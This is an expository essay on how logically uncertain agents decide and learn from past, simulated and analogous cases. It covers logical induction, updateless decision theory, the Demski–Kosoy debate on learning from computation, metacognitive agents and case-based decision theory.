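# How agents uncertain about logic should learn from past and analogous decisions

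## What does it mean to decide under logical uncertainty?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent knows but that it has not yet computed or proved. A chess player who knows every rule may still be unsure whether White can force a win from a given position, and a programmer can read every line of a program without knowing what it will print. Any agent with limited computing time is uncertain about most of what its knowledge implies, but it still has to act. It can learn from how similar decisions turned out, including decisions it has only simulated, though such learning can mislead it.

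Suppose someone offers an agent, for $8, a ticket that pays $100 if the digit of pi at place 10^1,000,000 is a 7. Arithmetic alone determines the digit, but the agent can't finish the calculation before the offer expires. Most people would put the chance at one in ten, value the ticket at $10 and buy it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with uncertainty about an unseen coin toss, because thinking alone can settle a digit of pi but can't reveal how the coin landed.

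Standard probability theory does not allow the agent to assign a probability of one in ten. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. That fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and an agent certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, by the same argument the agent must be certain of that, so the only permitted probabilities are 0 and 1. The theory in effect assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this assumption with Alexei, a player who can hold an entire video game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but he always knows what follows from the rules of a given game.

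The classic defence of the probability rules requires the same thing. It rests on the Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can always build one against an agent who has not, so requiring an agent never to lose to anybody is too strict. Logical induction is a precise version of a weaker requirement, that an agent should not lose without limit to bettors with modest computing power.

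### Logical induction

Imagine a market in sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the market posts a price for every sentence, and anyone may buy or sell at that price. These prices are the reasoner's probabilities, so P_n(φ) = 0.1 means that a share in φ costs 10 cents on day n, after n stages of computation.

A slow deductive process runs alongside the market and publishes a growing list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. On any day, many assignments of "true" and "false" to sentences remain compatible with the list, and a portfolio of shares has a value under each.

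A trader is a betting strategy that a computer can run efficiently. On day n, it produces buy and sell orders in time polynomial in n, and these orders may depend on all prices up to that day. The orders must vary continuously with prices, so that a tiny price change cannot flip a trader from buying to selling. Without this condition, some sentences would have no stable price. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold otherwise would profit at every price.

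A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all truth assignments not yet ruled out, never drops below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader exploits. If a market kept "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day, risking a limited sum until the proof appeared and gaining 50 cents a day from then on, so the market would not be a logical inductor. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If "φ or ψ" is provable but neither part is, then ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment.

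Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing one from two routines. On day n, the first routine takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders, caps what each can lose, and pools their orders, giving less weight to traders further down the list. The second routine searches for prices at which the pooled order can gain at most 2^−n dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist because the order varies continuously with prices. The pool's total gain therefore stays below one dollar. Any efficient trader able to exploit the market would make the pool's gains unlimited, so no such trader exists.

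This criterion implies that the price of every sentence converges, because a trader could otherwise keep buying low and selling high forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and refutable sentences at 0. More usefully, prices can become accurate before the sentences are proved. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. The sentences "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" are easy to write down, and P_n of the nth sentence approaches 1 as n grows, even if running the program on input n would take far longer than n days.

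The result closest to the bet on pi concerns sequences that look random. If no strategy available to the traders can pick out a subsequence whose sentences are true more or less often than the rest, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches the fraction of sentences in the whole sequence that are true. Suppose that fraction is 10%. If the price repeatedly fell below 10% by some fixed margin, a trader could profit by buying each time, because about one share in ten would pay out. This gives a formal basis to the ordinary habit of judging a case one cannot work out by how often similar cases went one way or the other.

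These guarantees concern infinite sequences and barely constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that one can overwrite the prices on any finite number of days, for instance by setting every price on day 23 to zero, and still have a logical inductor. There is also no general way to compute how long to wait for a price to become accurate. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence, a day after which its price must stay above 99% if it is a theorem, and could do the same for every threshold closer to 100%. One could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by checking its price after each of those days, but no program can decide this for every sentence. An agent facing the $8 ticket on day 50 therefore has no guarantee that P_50 is anywhere near one in ten.

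One objection, from 2026, is that the logical induction criterion is too strong to model real bounded reasoners. One example is the nth digit of pi on day n, rather than a far more remote digit. A program can compute that digit in time polynomial in n, so a trader can too, and in the long run the prices must give the correct digit on time. A sensible person asked for the ten-thousandth digit would just give each possibility a one in ten chance. The known algorithm must also run every trader eventually, and nobody has a practical approximation that keeps the guarantees. The objection seems right about logical induction as it stands, but it has less force against the general idea, since Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter notion of efficiency would yield cruder inductors that run faster. They also acknowledge that their own algorithm is impractical and does not choose what to think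 about.

### From probabilities to decisions

A logical inductor supplies probabilities but does not act on them. The simplest decision rule built on it uses conditional prices, defined as in ordinary probability theory:

P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ)

Let U be the agent's utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. U is a definite number that the agent may not yet be able to compute. On day n, the expected value of U if the agent takes action a is the average of the n conditional prices P_n("U > i/n" | "I take a") for i from 0 to n − 1. The agent takes the available action with the highest expected value. In dollars, buying the ticket at a probability of one in ten has an expected gain of $2 and declining it has a gain of zero, so the agent buys.

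With a Bayesian probability distribution in place of market prices, this is evidential decision theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) discusses it as one of the earliest accounts of what "would happen" if an agent acted in a given way. It suits a logically uncertain agent because the agent's choice is a logical fact, namely what its program returns on a given input. The agent can be unsure of that fact and can notice what tends to go with it. But the rule requires every action to have positive probability. If P_n("I take a") is zero, the fraction above is undefined. Garrabrant and colleagues adopt the convention that it then equals 1, which is convenient for their proofs but would assign the highest possible utility to any action the agent was sure it would not take. Actions with a small but positive probability are also a problem, because the agent has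 little experience from which to estimate their results.

The rule's recommendation also depends on when the agent applies it. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. He sends a message demanding $100 million in only two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. Once the message has arrived, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, so the agent's conditional expected loss is $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses. It therefore pays. Before any message arrives, however, refusing is the better policy. An agent disposed to refuse loses $0.6 million on average, from the scandal alone. An agent disposed to pay loses about $100.2 million on average, because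 it hands over the money in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and still suffers the scandal in the rest.

The second comparison is between policies. A policy is a rule that says what to do for each thing the agent might observe or compute. An agent is updateless if it chooses its policy using the probabilities it held before an observation and keeps to that policy afterwards. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. In version 1.0, the agent does not revise its probabilities after an observation. It uses its original probabilities to evaluate what would happen if its program returned each action on that observation, and takes the best action. This is enough to make it refuse the researcher. Version 1.1 ranks whole policies, picks one, and then looks up what that policy prescribes for the actual observation. The difference matters when an agent must coordinate with itself. Suppose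 two copies of a program, one shown the number 1 and the other the number 2, win $10 if one answers A and the other B. Under version 1.0, each copy picks its letter separately, and both may pick A. Under version 1.1, both copies run the same search over policies and break ties in the same way, so they choose the same policy, such as "A on 1, B on 2". If an agent learns by calculating as well as by observing, it also matters how much it calculates before choosing the policy.

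### Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

Newcomb's problem is one of three that recur in this literature. A predictor sets out two boxes, and the agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor makes its prediction before the agent chooses. If it is right with probability p whichever way the agent chooses, the conditional rule gives an expected $1,000,000 × p for taking one box and $1,000,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000 for taking both, so taking one box has the higher expected value when p exceeds 0.5005. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, recommends taking both, because the extra $1,000 is there whatever the opaque box contains. If the predictor runs the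 agent's own program, the contents of the opaque box are a logical fact, like the digit of pi.

The other two problems are games for two players who choose without communicating. In the table the first player's payoff comes first.

| First player's move, second player's move | Prisoner's Dilemma (yield = cooperate, press = defect) | Chicken (yield = swerve, press = drive straight) |
|---|---|---|
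| Yield, yield | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Yield, press | 0, 5 | −1, +1 |
| Press, yield | 5, 0 | +1, −1 |
| Press, press | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Soares and Fallenstein consider the game between two identical deterministic agents. An agent that reasons causally treats the other's move as independent of its own. If the other cooperates with probability q, then with the payoffs above cooperation yields 3q and defection 4q + 1, so defection is better for every q. But two copies of one program always make the same move, so an agent that conditions on its own move expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. Conditioning can also favor cooperation when the players are not exact copies. If the other makes the same move with probability r, cooperation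 yields 3r and defection 5 − 4r, so cooperation is better when r exceeds 5/7, about 71%.

Many decision theorists hold that defecting is rational even against a perfect copy, since neither player's move affects the other's. Soares and Fallenstein agree that someone who could rewrite one agent after the copying but before the game should make it defect. But they think this causal view is wrong about an agent that will face an exact copy, because the two cannot make different moves. The disagreement depends largely on whether a logical connection between two moves should count in the same way as a causal one, as it does under the conditional rule.

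In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each prefers to go straight if the other swerves and to swerve if the other goes straight. If a driver treats the other's move as independent of its own and expects the other to go straight with probability s, going straight yields 1 − 11s and swerving yields −s, so swerving is better whenever s exceeds 10%. Against an exact copy, the conditional rule again favours the milder move, since swerving yields 0 and going straight yields −10. Against any other opponent, the driver needs an estimate of s, and if it cannot work out the opponent's program in time, it must base that estimate on other games.

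## How can an agent learn from decisions it has only simulated?

An agent that has never played Chicken can't estimate from past games how often opposing drivers go straight, but it can imagine games, work out how each would end, and treat the results as experience. In 2019 Abram Demski, who works on decision theory, argued that sufficiently advanced agents are likely to learn this way, and that a theory of rational agents should therefore cover reasoning about logic. Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, agreed that agents can learn from computations but saw no need for formal logic.

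### Reward, prediction and logic

Kosoy started from the view that predictive accuracy is enough to judge a hypothesis, and that the hypothesis's mathematical implications matter only if they change what the agent expects to perceive. Demski replied that one could equally doubt whether an agent should care about prediction, since it ultimately wants reward.

An agent can learn from reward alone by trying out strategies and favouring those that have earned the most on average. The strategies may use the agent's observations to choose actions, but they don't have to forecast anything. This is called model-free reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. A model-based learner also builds a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. Demski's first premise is that reward is the task that matters, though it may be hard to learn from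 reward alone.

His second premise is that prediction, though a very different task, helps with the first. It offers far more feedback, because an agent can test a forecast at every moment, even while it only watches. Someone who has spent a year in the passenger seat, for example, has learned a good deal about traffic without ever steering. Demski adds that prediction uses up computing time, so an agent should predict mainly while it still lacks an effective strategy.

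Demski concedes that this premise is hard to prove, because a model-free learner could end up with a strategy that makes its own predictions internally. Perhaps the most one can say for explicit prediction is that it gives the agent a better set of strategies to start from. He thinks that if the standard mathematical criteria can't be used to show more than this, the criteria are at fault, since any sufficiently intelligent agent seems to learn from prediction.

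The third premise extends the pattern to logic. An agent can learn about a kind of situation by reasoning before it has observed one, just as it can learn by watching before it has acted in one. It can set itself puzzles, such as what a program will print or who will win an imaginary game, and check its answers by computing them. Demski would not limit the puzzles to programs that are sure to halt, because any such limit might exclude something instructive. He would also allow loosely specified scenarios that are closer to real life.

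He argues from behaviour. If an agent acts well in a situation that it has watched but never intervened in, he concludes that it has learned from observation, whatever its design. If it quickly picks up a game that demands a lot of reasoning, he suspects that it learned from simulated play. This makes it plausible that simulation helps, but it does not show that a theory of agents must treat logic separately, because a strategy that the agent selected for its reward could also do the simulating.

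### Chess, and the step from small cases to large ones

Demski's main example is chess. Once an agent knows the rules, it can play both sides of as many games as it has time for. Every result follows from the rules, so the agent can learn as much from a checkmate in a simulated game as from one on a board. Its thinking time, rather than the number of games it has physically played, should then limit its skill.

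Demski wants this practice to come from the agent's general way of thinking, because a designer who programmed self-play for chess would have to write another program for each new problem. Demski adopts a criterion he credits to Jack Gallagher: a theorist may treat a decision problem as one of a sequence to ask whether an agent learns to do well, but the agent should not know what the sequence is. Knowing the sequence would tell the agent which cases resemble its own, and it has to work that out for itself.

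No agent can play out every game of chess, but it can train its methods of judgement on positions simple enough to search completely. For example, it can search every continuation of an ending with two kings and a pawn to test the rule of thumb that a king should get in front of its own pawn. It can also test more general habits, such as how far to trust a shallow search, and then use the ones that worked when it faces positions too complicated to search. In the discussion under *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), Demski describes an agent that learns its strategy by reasoning about scenarios similar to its own but "smaller". He also sketches a system that receives the source code of an entire problem, including its own code. The system spends the first part of its thinking time on smaller problems drawn at random, and in each it tries only to maximize the score on that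 problem.

The step from small cases to large ones is the weakest part of this proposal. Arbital's *Learning and logic*, an essay on training machines to judge logical sentences, explains why. A learner can train only on sentences simple enough for someone to check, so it gets no practice on hard ones, and nobody can tell whether it judges those correctly. What it learns might carry over for something as regular as multiplication. But judging sentences in general draws on many abilities at once, and a learner that does well on easy sentences might judge hard ones badly. Training it on people's best guesses about hard sentences would only teach it to reproduce those guesses.

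Logical induction overcomes this difficulty only in the long run, as proofs of the larger cases become available and traders that generalized wrongly from small ones lose money. An agent may have to act long before then.

*Learning and logic* suggests training on hard sentences directly, by checking the learner's probabilities for consistency instead of accuracy. One learner assigns probabilities, and a second earns rewards for catching it in contradictions. For instance, the probability of φ should equal the probability of "φ and ψ" plus the probability of "φ and not ψ", and anyone can check this without knowing whether φ is true. Suppose the first learner is confident that a property holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for a number it holds for the next, but doubts that it holds for 1,000,000. The second learner can ask about 500,000 and keep halving the interval. After about twenty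 questions, it finds two neighbouring numbers where the first learner thinks the property probably holds for the smaller but probably doesn't for the larger. This conflicts with the first learner's belief that the property carries over from each number to the next, although the conflict may be slight.

The first learner will always have inconsistencies somewhere, and the challenger has no incentive to look for the ones that bear on the agent's question. One possible remedy is to reward the challenger for asking questions that seem correlated with the agent's own, but Arbital offers no principled reason to expect this to work. The essay describes the missing incentive as the scheme's most serious defect and calls the scheme useless without a solution.

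### Kosoy's objections and Demski's replies

Kosoy's broadest objection is that a theory of intelligent agents should begin with criteria of good performance and leave the mechanism open. She argues that nobody knows in detail how such agents work, but we should be able to say what an intelligent agent is. Her usual criterion is a bound on regret, which is the reward an agent could have earned with the best policy for its environment minus the reward it did earn. This criterion doesn't mention prediction, but the algorithms with which she proves such bounds do make predictions. They pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act as if it were true for a while, and then revise the probabilities. Prediction is therefore justified because it helps an agent meet the bound. She asks what precise advantage an agent would gain by making up mathematical puzzles.

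Demski replies that he cares about criteria too, but is less sure which notion of regret is right. He wants one that captures things he is trying to understand. He gives the example of logical induction, which clarified for him how a mathematician can reasonably believe a conjecture before anyone has proved it. He considers that worthwhile even if logical induction had never improved a bound on reward. Kosoy does not accept the contrast, since she also keeps refining her criteria.

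Kosoy also doubts that logic has any meaningful connection to reward. She says there are natural models of how better prediction leads to better decisions, but she knows of none for logic. An agent could use logic to prove theorems about programs it can't finish running, but she does not believe this leads to anything tractable that a simpler approach without logic couldn't also provide. Demski answers that he never proposed proofs as a substitute for running programs. In his proposal, an agent tests ways of reasoning on programs it can run, and so gets better at judging those it can't. Kosoy thinks this idea has merit, but sees no reason to study it with formal logic.

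Kosoy seems to be right on this point, because the agent in the chess example doesn't need a proof system. It only needs to run computations and generalize from the results. Demski's stronger reason for bringing in logic concerns agents that can read each other's source code. He thinks a single game between such agents becomes like a repeated one. Even in this case, Kosoy would rather study a population of learners who meet in pairs, see each other's code, and learn from experience how to reason about it.

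The third dispute is about whether an agent's learning history matters. In a comment on Finnveden's post, Kosoy argues that one can't first assume a model of the world and then ask what an agent should decide, because a type of model means little without a method for learning models of that type. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent is supposed to believe that the predictor is reliable, but it must have learned this somehow, just as an agent needs some training to discover the rules of chess. Any reinforcement learner that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly ends up taking one box, because that brings the money. In the model it learns, taking one box makes the money appear.

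Demski agrees that learning and deciding belong together, and that an agent needs experience to understand the rules of a game, though it may get that experience indirectly, without ever having played. He claims that a history long enough to teach an agent the rules can be far too short to teach it to play well, and that the agent can make up the difference by thinking. He also points out that an agent based on logical induction learns from any sufficiently analogous case within logic, even one it has never met in its own past. Its experience therefore does not form the kind of well-defined sequence that many learning theorems require.

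He had said that such an agent gets many tries before its first real one. Kosoy objected that a theorem ruling out some kind of performance rules it out for every agent, including those that simulate. The advantage of simulating therefore needs a precise statement, and she then proposed one.

### Turing reinforcement learning

Kosoy's alternative, which she called Turing reinforcement learning and described at the time as half-baked, connects a reinforcement learner to a computer. The learner can run any program on the computer for a limited time, and it knows from the start that a program's answers will be consistent. Its hypotheses can be incomplete. For example, a hypothesis might specify only that a certain part of the world behaves like the output of a particular program. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, which has a fixed stock of hypotheses, this one can decide which programs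 are worth running and when.

She illustrates the benefit with two programs that compute the same function. P1 is short but slow, and P2 is long but fast. Because P1 is short, the hypothesis that it governs some part of the world is simple, and the agent needs few observations to learn it. But P1 may produce its answer too late for the agent to use. The same hypothesis about P2 would be easy to act on, but it is so complex that the agent would need a great many observations to learn it directly.

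Suppose a machine displays a number and pays $1 if the agent enters the matching digit, 0 or 1, within a second. Two programs compute the right digit. P1 is 100 bits long and takes an hour to run, while P2 is 10,000 bits long and takes a millisecond. If each trial supplies about one bit of information, the agent needs roughly 100 trials to identify P1 and 10,000 to identify P2. After 100 trials, it knows the rule but can't answer in time. Between trials, it can run P1 on inputs it chooses and look for a fast program that gives the same answers. At one bit per comparison, it needs about 10,000 comparisons to settle on P2. It can then answer within the second, after about 9,900 fewer trials than it would need to learn P2 from the machine alone.

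The comparisons take 10,000 hours, more than a year on a single computer, so the method is worthwhile only when computation is easier to obtain than real trials. Kosoy suggests that the story could become a rigorous criterion. If a truth about the world has a mathematical part and a physical part, the agent should learn to exploit it given enough computations for the complexity of the mathematical part and enough observations for that of the physical part. This would give Demski's "many tries" a definite meaning, since simulated tries would count only towards the mathematical part.

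Her example assumes that P1 takes a lot of computation, but not so much that the agent can't finish it. Chess does not meet that condition. A short program can find the best move by searching every possible game, but no agent could wait for it to finish from the opening position. The agent can compare a fast method of play with exhaustive search only in simple endings, and must trust that what worked there carries over to other positions. Turing reinforcement learning therefore explains well how an agent can learn from computations it can complete in its spare time. For larger computations, it still depends on this kind of generalization, which *Learning and logic* calls into question.

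### Metacognitive agents

In her status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy renames these learners metacognitive agents. She drops "reinforcement learning" from the name because it suggests that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Real environments contain traps, which are irreversible actions such as jumping off a cliff. Running a program is usually harmless, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations without risking anything irreversible.

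Traps also make planning hard. Finding a nearly optimal plan is NP-hard even for an agent that knows its world is one of a few simple, deterministic ones, so no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case. The agent is therefore logically uncertain about which plan is best. In later notes, Kosoy sketches a remedy for cases where the agent can easily compute what it should expect to see after any course of events. It can then practise in simulation, where a bad move does no harm, and look for a simpler description of its situation, such as one that marks certain actions as safe. A second learning process uses that description to act in the real world.

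The status report also explains why Kosoy does not simply build on logical induction. She objects that it is slow and impractical, and that its guarantees concern the accuracy of beliefs, not success in reaching goals. It also assumes that theorems arrive in a fixed order, which she expects to be astronomically less efficient than choosing which programs to run. Finally, a logical inductor doesn't use what it has learned to improve how it learns.

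It is harder to say what should replace those guarantees. Kosoy's later notes consider two simple standards and reject both. The first requires the agent to do as well as its uncertainty about computations allows, ignoring its ability to run programs. This is too weak, because the agent can get a higher payoff by running programs. The second requires it to do as well as a logically omniscient agent, which knows what every program outputs, and this is typically out of reach. Her own standard lies between the two and takes into account what the agent can find out by computing. It relies on the mathematics of incomplete hypotheses, which has since developed further. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a later paper from her programme, uses models that assign each decision a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

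For learning about the computations themselves, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes starting with finite automata, simple machines with a limited number of internal states. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton using two kinds of query. The first returns what the automaton does on a given input. The second returns whether a guess about the automaton is right, with a counterexample if it is wrong. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton. A metacognitive agent can answer the first kind of query by running a program. It cannot directly check whether a guess is right, but it can test the guess on programs drawn at random from a known distribution, and any failure serves as a counterexample. Whether an agent could use such a procedure to plan its actions is one of the report's open problems. Even if it could, random testing shows only that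 a guess is accurate for programs like those in the sample, so an agent that had sampled only chess problems would have no assurance that its guess was accurate for a game of Chicken.

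## Which other decisions count as analogous?

Any estimate drawn from past or simulated cases depends on which cases the agent groups together. Statisticians call the choice of group the reference class problem. Suppose a driver about to play Chicken has simulated 200 games, and the opponent went straight in 16 of them, or 8%. Swerving becomes the better move at 10%, so the driver should go straight. But suppose the present opponent can read the driver's program. In the 40 simulated games where the opponent could also do this, the opponent went straight in 10, or 25%, so the driver should swerve. The driver could narrow the group further, to opponents who also have the same amount of computing time, but each extra condition leaves fewer cases to count.

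Under Gallagher's criterion, the theorist groups the cases into a sequence that the agent does not know. The theorist needs a sequence because a single choice reveals little about an agent that may have started with poor probabilities and still be learning. The theorist can reasonably ask only that the agent eventually does well on problems that an agent could learn.

Anyone who gives the agent the sequence has already interpreted the situation for it. If a designer tells the driver that this is game 41 in a series against opponents who can read its program, the designer has decided which features matter, and the driver only has to count. Demski doesn't mind an agent treating its own history as a training sequence, since it lives through events in order. But simulated cases come in no particular order, and nobody has marked the ones that resemble the present decision.

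### Averaging decision theory

Gallagher used the criterion to explain what was wrong with averaging decision theory, an earlier proposal by Demski. As *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* describes it, the agent faces a sequence of problems and has a finite list of strategies. Before the nth problem, it calculates the average utility that each strategy would have earned over the first n − 1 problems. It switches strategies only if another strategy's average exceeds that of its current one by more than a small margin ε. The margin stops it from switching back and forth forever between strategies that do about equally well. The proposal assumes a method for working out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

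Under this rule, the agent's average converges to a limit at most ε below that of the best strategy on the list, provided two conditions hold. Each strategy's average must converge, and any two strategies that agree from some point on must have the same limit, so that early mistakes don't affect the long-run average. After some point, no strategy's average will ever again move by as much as ε/2. A strategy that is then more than ε behind another can never overtake it, so the agent abandons each strategy at most once more and eventually keeps one permanently. From then on it acts as that strategy does, so its long-run average is the same. If an early decision affects the average forever, the second condition fails, and the agent ignores that lasting effect when it chooses.

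Demski designed the rule with counterfactual mugging in mind, a problem in which a reliable predictor asks for $100 if a certain digit of pi is even, and pays $10,000 if the digit is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even. If the agent already knows the digit is even, paying will only cost it $100. An agent using asymptotic decision theory therefore refuses, because it considers the expected reward in the present round. An agent using averaging decision theory considers the whole sequence of problems. If the problems use consecutive digits of pi and half of these are odd, always paying earns an average of ($10,000 − $100)/2 = $4,950 per problem and refusing earns nothing, so this agent pays.

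If the odd digits are removed from the sequence, every remaining problem is a request for money. Paying then loses $100 on average, so the agent refuses. The agent is in the same situation as before when the predictor asks, and only the designer's choice of sequence has changed. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* compares the sequence to an updateless agent's initial probabilities, since both determine which possibilities the agent prepares for. The paper suggests choosing the broader sequence when there is no reason to do otherwise, but expresses little optimism about finding a universal one. An agent might do well on several sequences at once if none of them contains another, but here the original sequence contains the reduced one, and the two lead to opposite actions.

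Demski later acknowledged that the rule turns the problem of deciding well into one of specifying good training sequences, which it leaves to people. Gallagher's criterion rules this out but doesn't give the agent a way to group cases on its own. The agent could just as easily settle on the even digits and refuse.

A logical inductor groups cases on its own, by every pattern its traders can detect. This is right for forecasting, because someone who can tell that a digit is even shouldn't give "odd" a probability of one half. But in counterfactual mugging, grouping cases this finely separates the requests for money from the payouts, so refusing looks best. To pay, an agent must choose its policy using a broader group of cases than it would use to predict the digit.

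### Scoring acts by similarity

Economics has a theory in which resemblance is a matter of degree. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed that people choose acts by how well those acts turned out in similar problems. A case consists of a problem q, the act a that somebody chose and the result r. The similarity s(p, q) between the present problem p and the past problem q is a number from 0 to 1, and u(r) is the utility of the result. The score of an act is

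U(a) = the sum of s(p, q) × u(r) over all remembered cases in which someone chose a.

An act that nobody has tried scores zero.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* gives the example of a couple hiring a nanny. The couple could hardly list everything each candidate might do and assign it a probability, as standard decision theory requires. But they can ask for references and give more weight to those from employers whose circumstances were like their own. Another example is the American debate over military intervention in Bosnia. Supporters cited the Gulf War and opponents cited Vietnam, so they argued largely about which war was more similar to Bosnia.

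*Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) allows an agent to draw on its own experience, stories told by others, and hypothetical cases that express what it believes would have happened. An agent could therefore put its simulated decisions into memory alongside its real ones.

Take two acts. The agent remembers two cases of act A, one with similarity 0.9 and utility 3, the other with similarity 0.2 and utility 10. It remembers one case of act B, with similarity 0.5 and utility 6. The scores are

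U(A) = 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.7

U(B) = 0.5 × 6 = 3.0

so the agent chooses A. Gilboa and Schmeidler also consider a similarity-weighted average, which divides each score by the total similarity of its cases. A then gets 4.7/1.1, or about 4.3, and B gets 3.0/0.5 = 6, so the agent chooses B. Small changes in similarity can reverse either choice. If the agent decides that A's second case is irrelevant, A's sum drops to 2.7 and B wins under both rules. If it raises that case's similarity above 0.675, A wins under both.

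The sum favours acts with a long record. If all the cases are equally similar, an act that has yielded 1 ten times scores higher than an act that has yielded 4 twice. This is a drawback for an agent that chooses what to simulate, because it could raise an act's score just by simulating more games in which the act does moderately well. The average avoids this problem, but it treats one case as just as informative as a hundred.

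### Aspiration levels

The rule adds up utilities, so its choice depends on which outcomes count as positive. Gilboa and Schmeidler call the dividing line the aspiration level, H, and replace u(r) with u(r) − H. In the example above, raising H from 0 to 3 reduces A's sum to 1.4 and B's to 1.5, so the agent chooses B. An agent tries a new act only when every act it has tried scores below zero, so it stays with an act that keeps scoring above zero even if a new one would be better.

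Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent can avoid getting stuck by adjusting H. Their agent faces the same problem repeatedly, with a fixed list of acts, and each act's payoff is drawn from its own unchanging distribution. After every round, the agent moves H part of the way towards the highest average payoff of any act so far. This alone is not enough, because an agent that starts with a low H may stay with the first act it tries. But if H starts high enough, every act is disappointing, and each disappointment lowers that act's score, so the agent rotates through all the acts while H gradually falls. With a probability as close to 1 as one likes, the share of rounds in which it picks an act with the highest expected payoff approaches 100%.

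How high H has to start depends on the payoffs, which the agent doesn't know. A second theorem removes this dependence. The agent keeps resetting H to a fixed amount above the best average payoff so far, but does so more and more rarely. The share of best choices then approaches 100% with probability 1, for any starting level and any payoff distributions with finite mean and variance. The agent must still choose by the sum. If it chose by average payoff, it might never return to a good act that happened to have low payoffs in its first few trials.

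In both theorems, every past round is an instance of exactly the same problem, so the agent doesn't have to judge similarity. Results are weaker when it does. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, extended the theory so that an agent can also learn about an act from similar acts. For example, a shop that has charged $20 has some idea what would happen at $20.01. In *Case-Based Optimization* they had expected their optimality result to carry over to such settings, but Guerdjikova (2008) showed that in general it does not. If the similarity function is concave, the agent ends up choosing only acts at the extremes of the range, such as the lowest or highest price. She restored near-optimal behaviour by making parts of the function convex and changing how the aspiration level adapts. So whether the agent learns to choose well can depend on the shape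 of the similarity function, which the theory does not specify.

### Combining cases with theories

Agents also have general theories, which *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, 2020) combines with past cases. The support for an outcome is the similarity to the current problem of the past problems in which the act led to that outcome, plus the probability each theory gives the outcome, weighted by the agent's confidence in the theory. After each new case, the agent multiplies its confidence in each theory by the probability that theory gave to what happened. An event to which every theory gave a low probability therefore shifts weight to cases. If theories outweighed cases by ten to one before the event, and each theory gave it a probability of 1%, cases outweigh theories by ten to one afterwards.

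For example, a market analyst had to forecast how the Dow Jones index would react when the New York Stock Exchange reopened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He predicted a fall of 7%, based on how the index had fallen after earlier attacks such as Pearl Harbor, and he was quite accurate. A week earlier, before the attacks, he would probably have relied on general theories of the market instead.

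The model also improves on simple addition by assigning similarity to whole sets of past problems. A hundred cases with the same outcome may make the agent nearly certain, and a hundred more may add very little. The agent would then gain little by repeatedly simulating the same kind of success. But the evidence does not fully determine the balance between cases and theories. Gilboa and colleagues treat this balance as partly a matter of cognitive style, so two agents with the same theories and memories can reach different decisions.

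### Where similarity comes from

In the basic theory, new experience adds cases to memory but never changes the similarity function. Gilboa and Schmeidler discuss how someone might learn a better function, but say they have no profound results on this. They do show how an observer could infer the function from an agent's preferences, as economists infer probabilities from bets. However, every choice changes the agent's memory, and Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker note that one actual sequence of choices typically contains too little information to determine the function. The derivations therefore rely on what the agent would choose if its memories were different. The inferred function would describe the agent's own judgments of similarity, which could be wrong.

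The similarity function also reflects which cases an agent recalls. A voter might agree, if asked, that the Korean War resembled the conflict in Bosnia, but if he never thinks of Korea, its similarity is effectively zero. The same goes for any game that an agent doesn't think to simulate.

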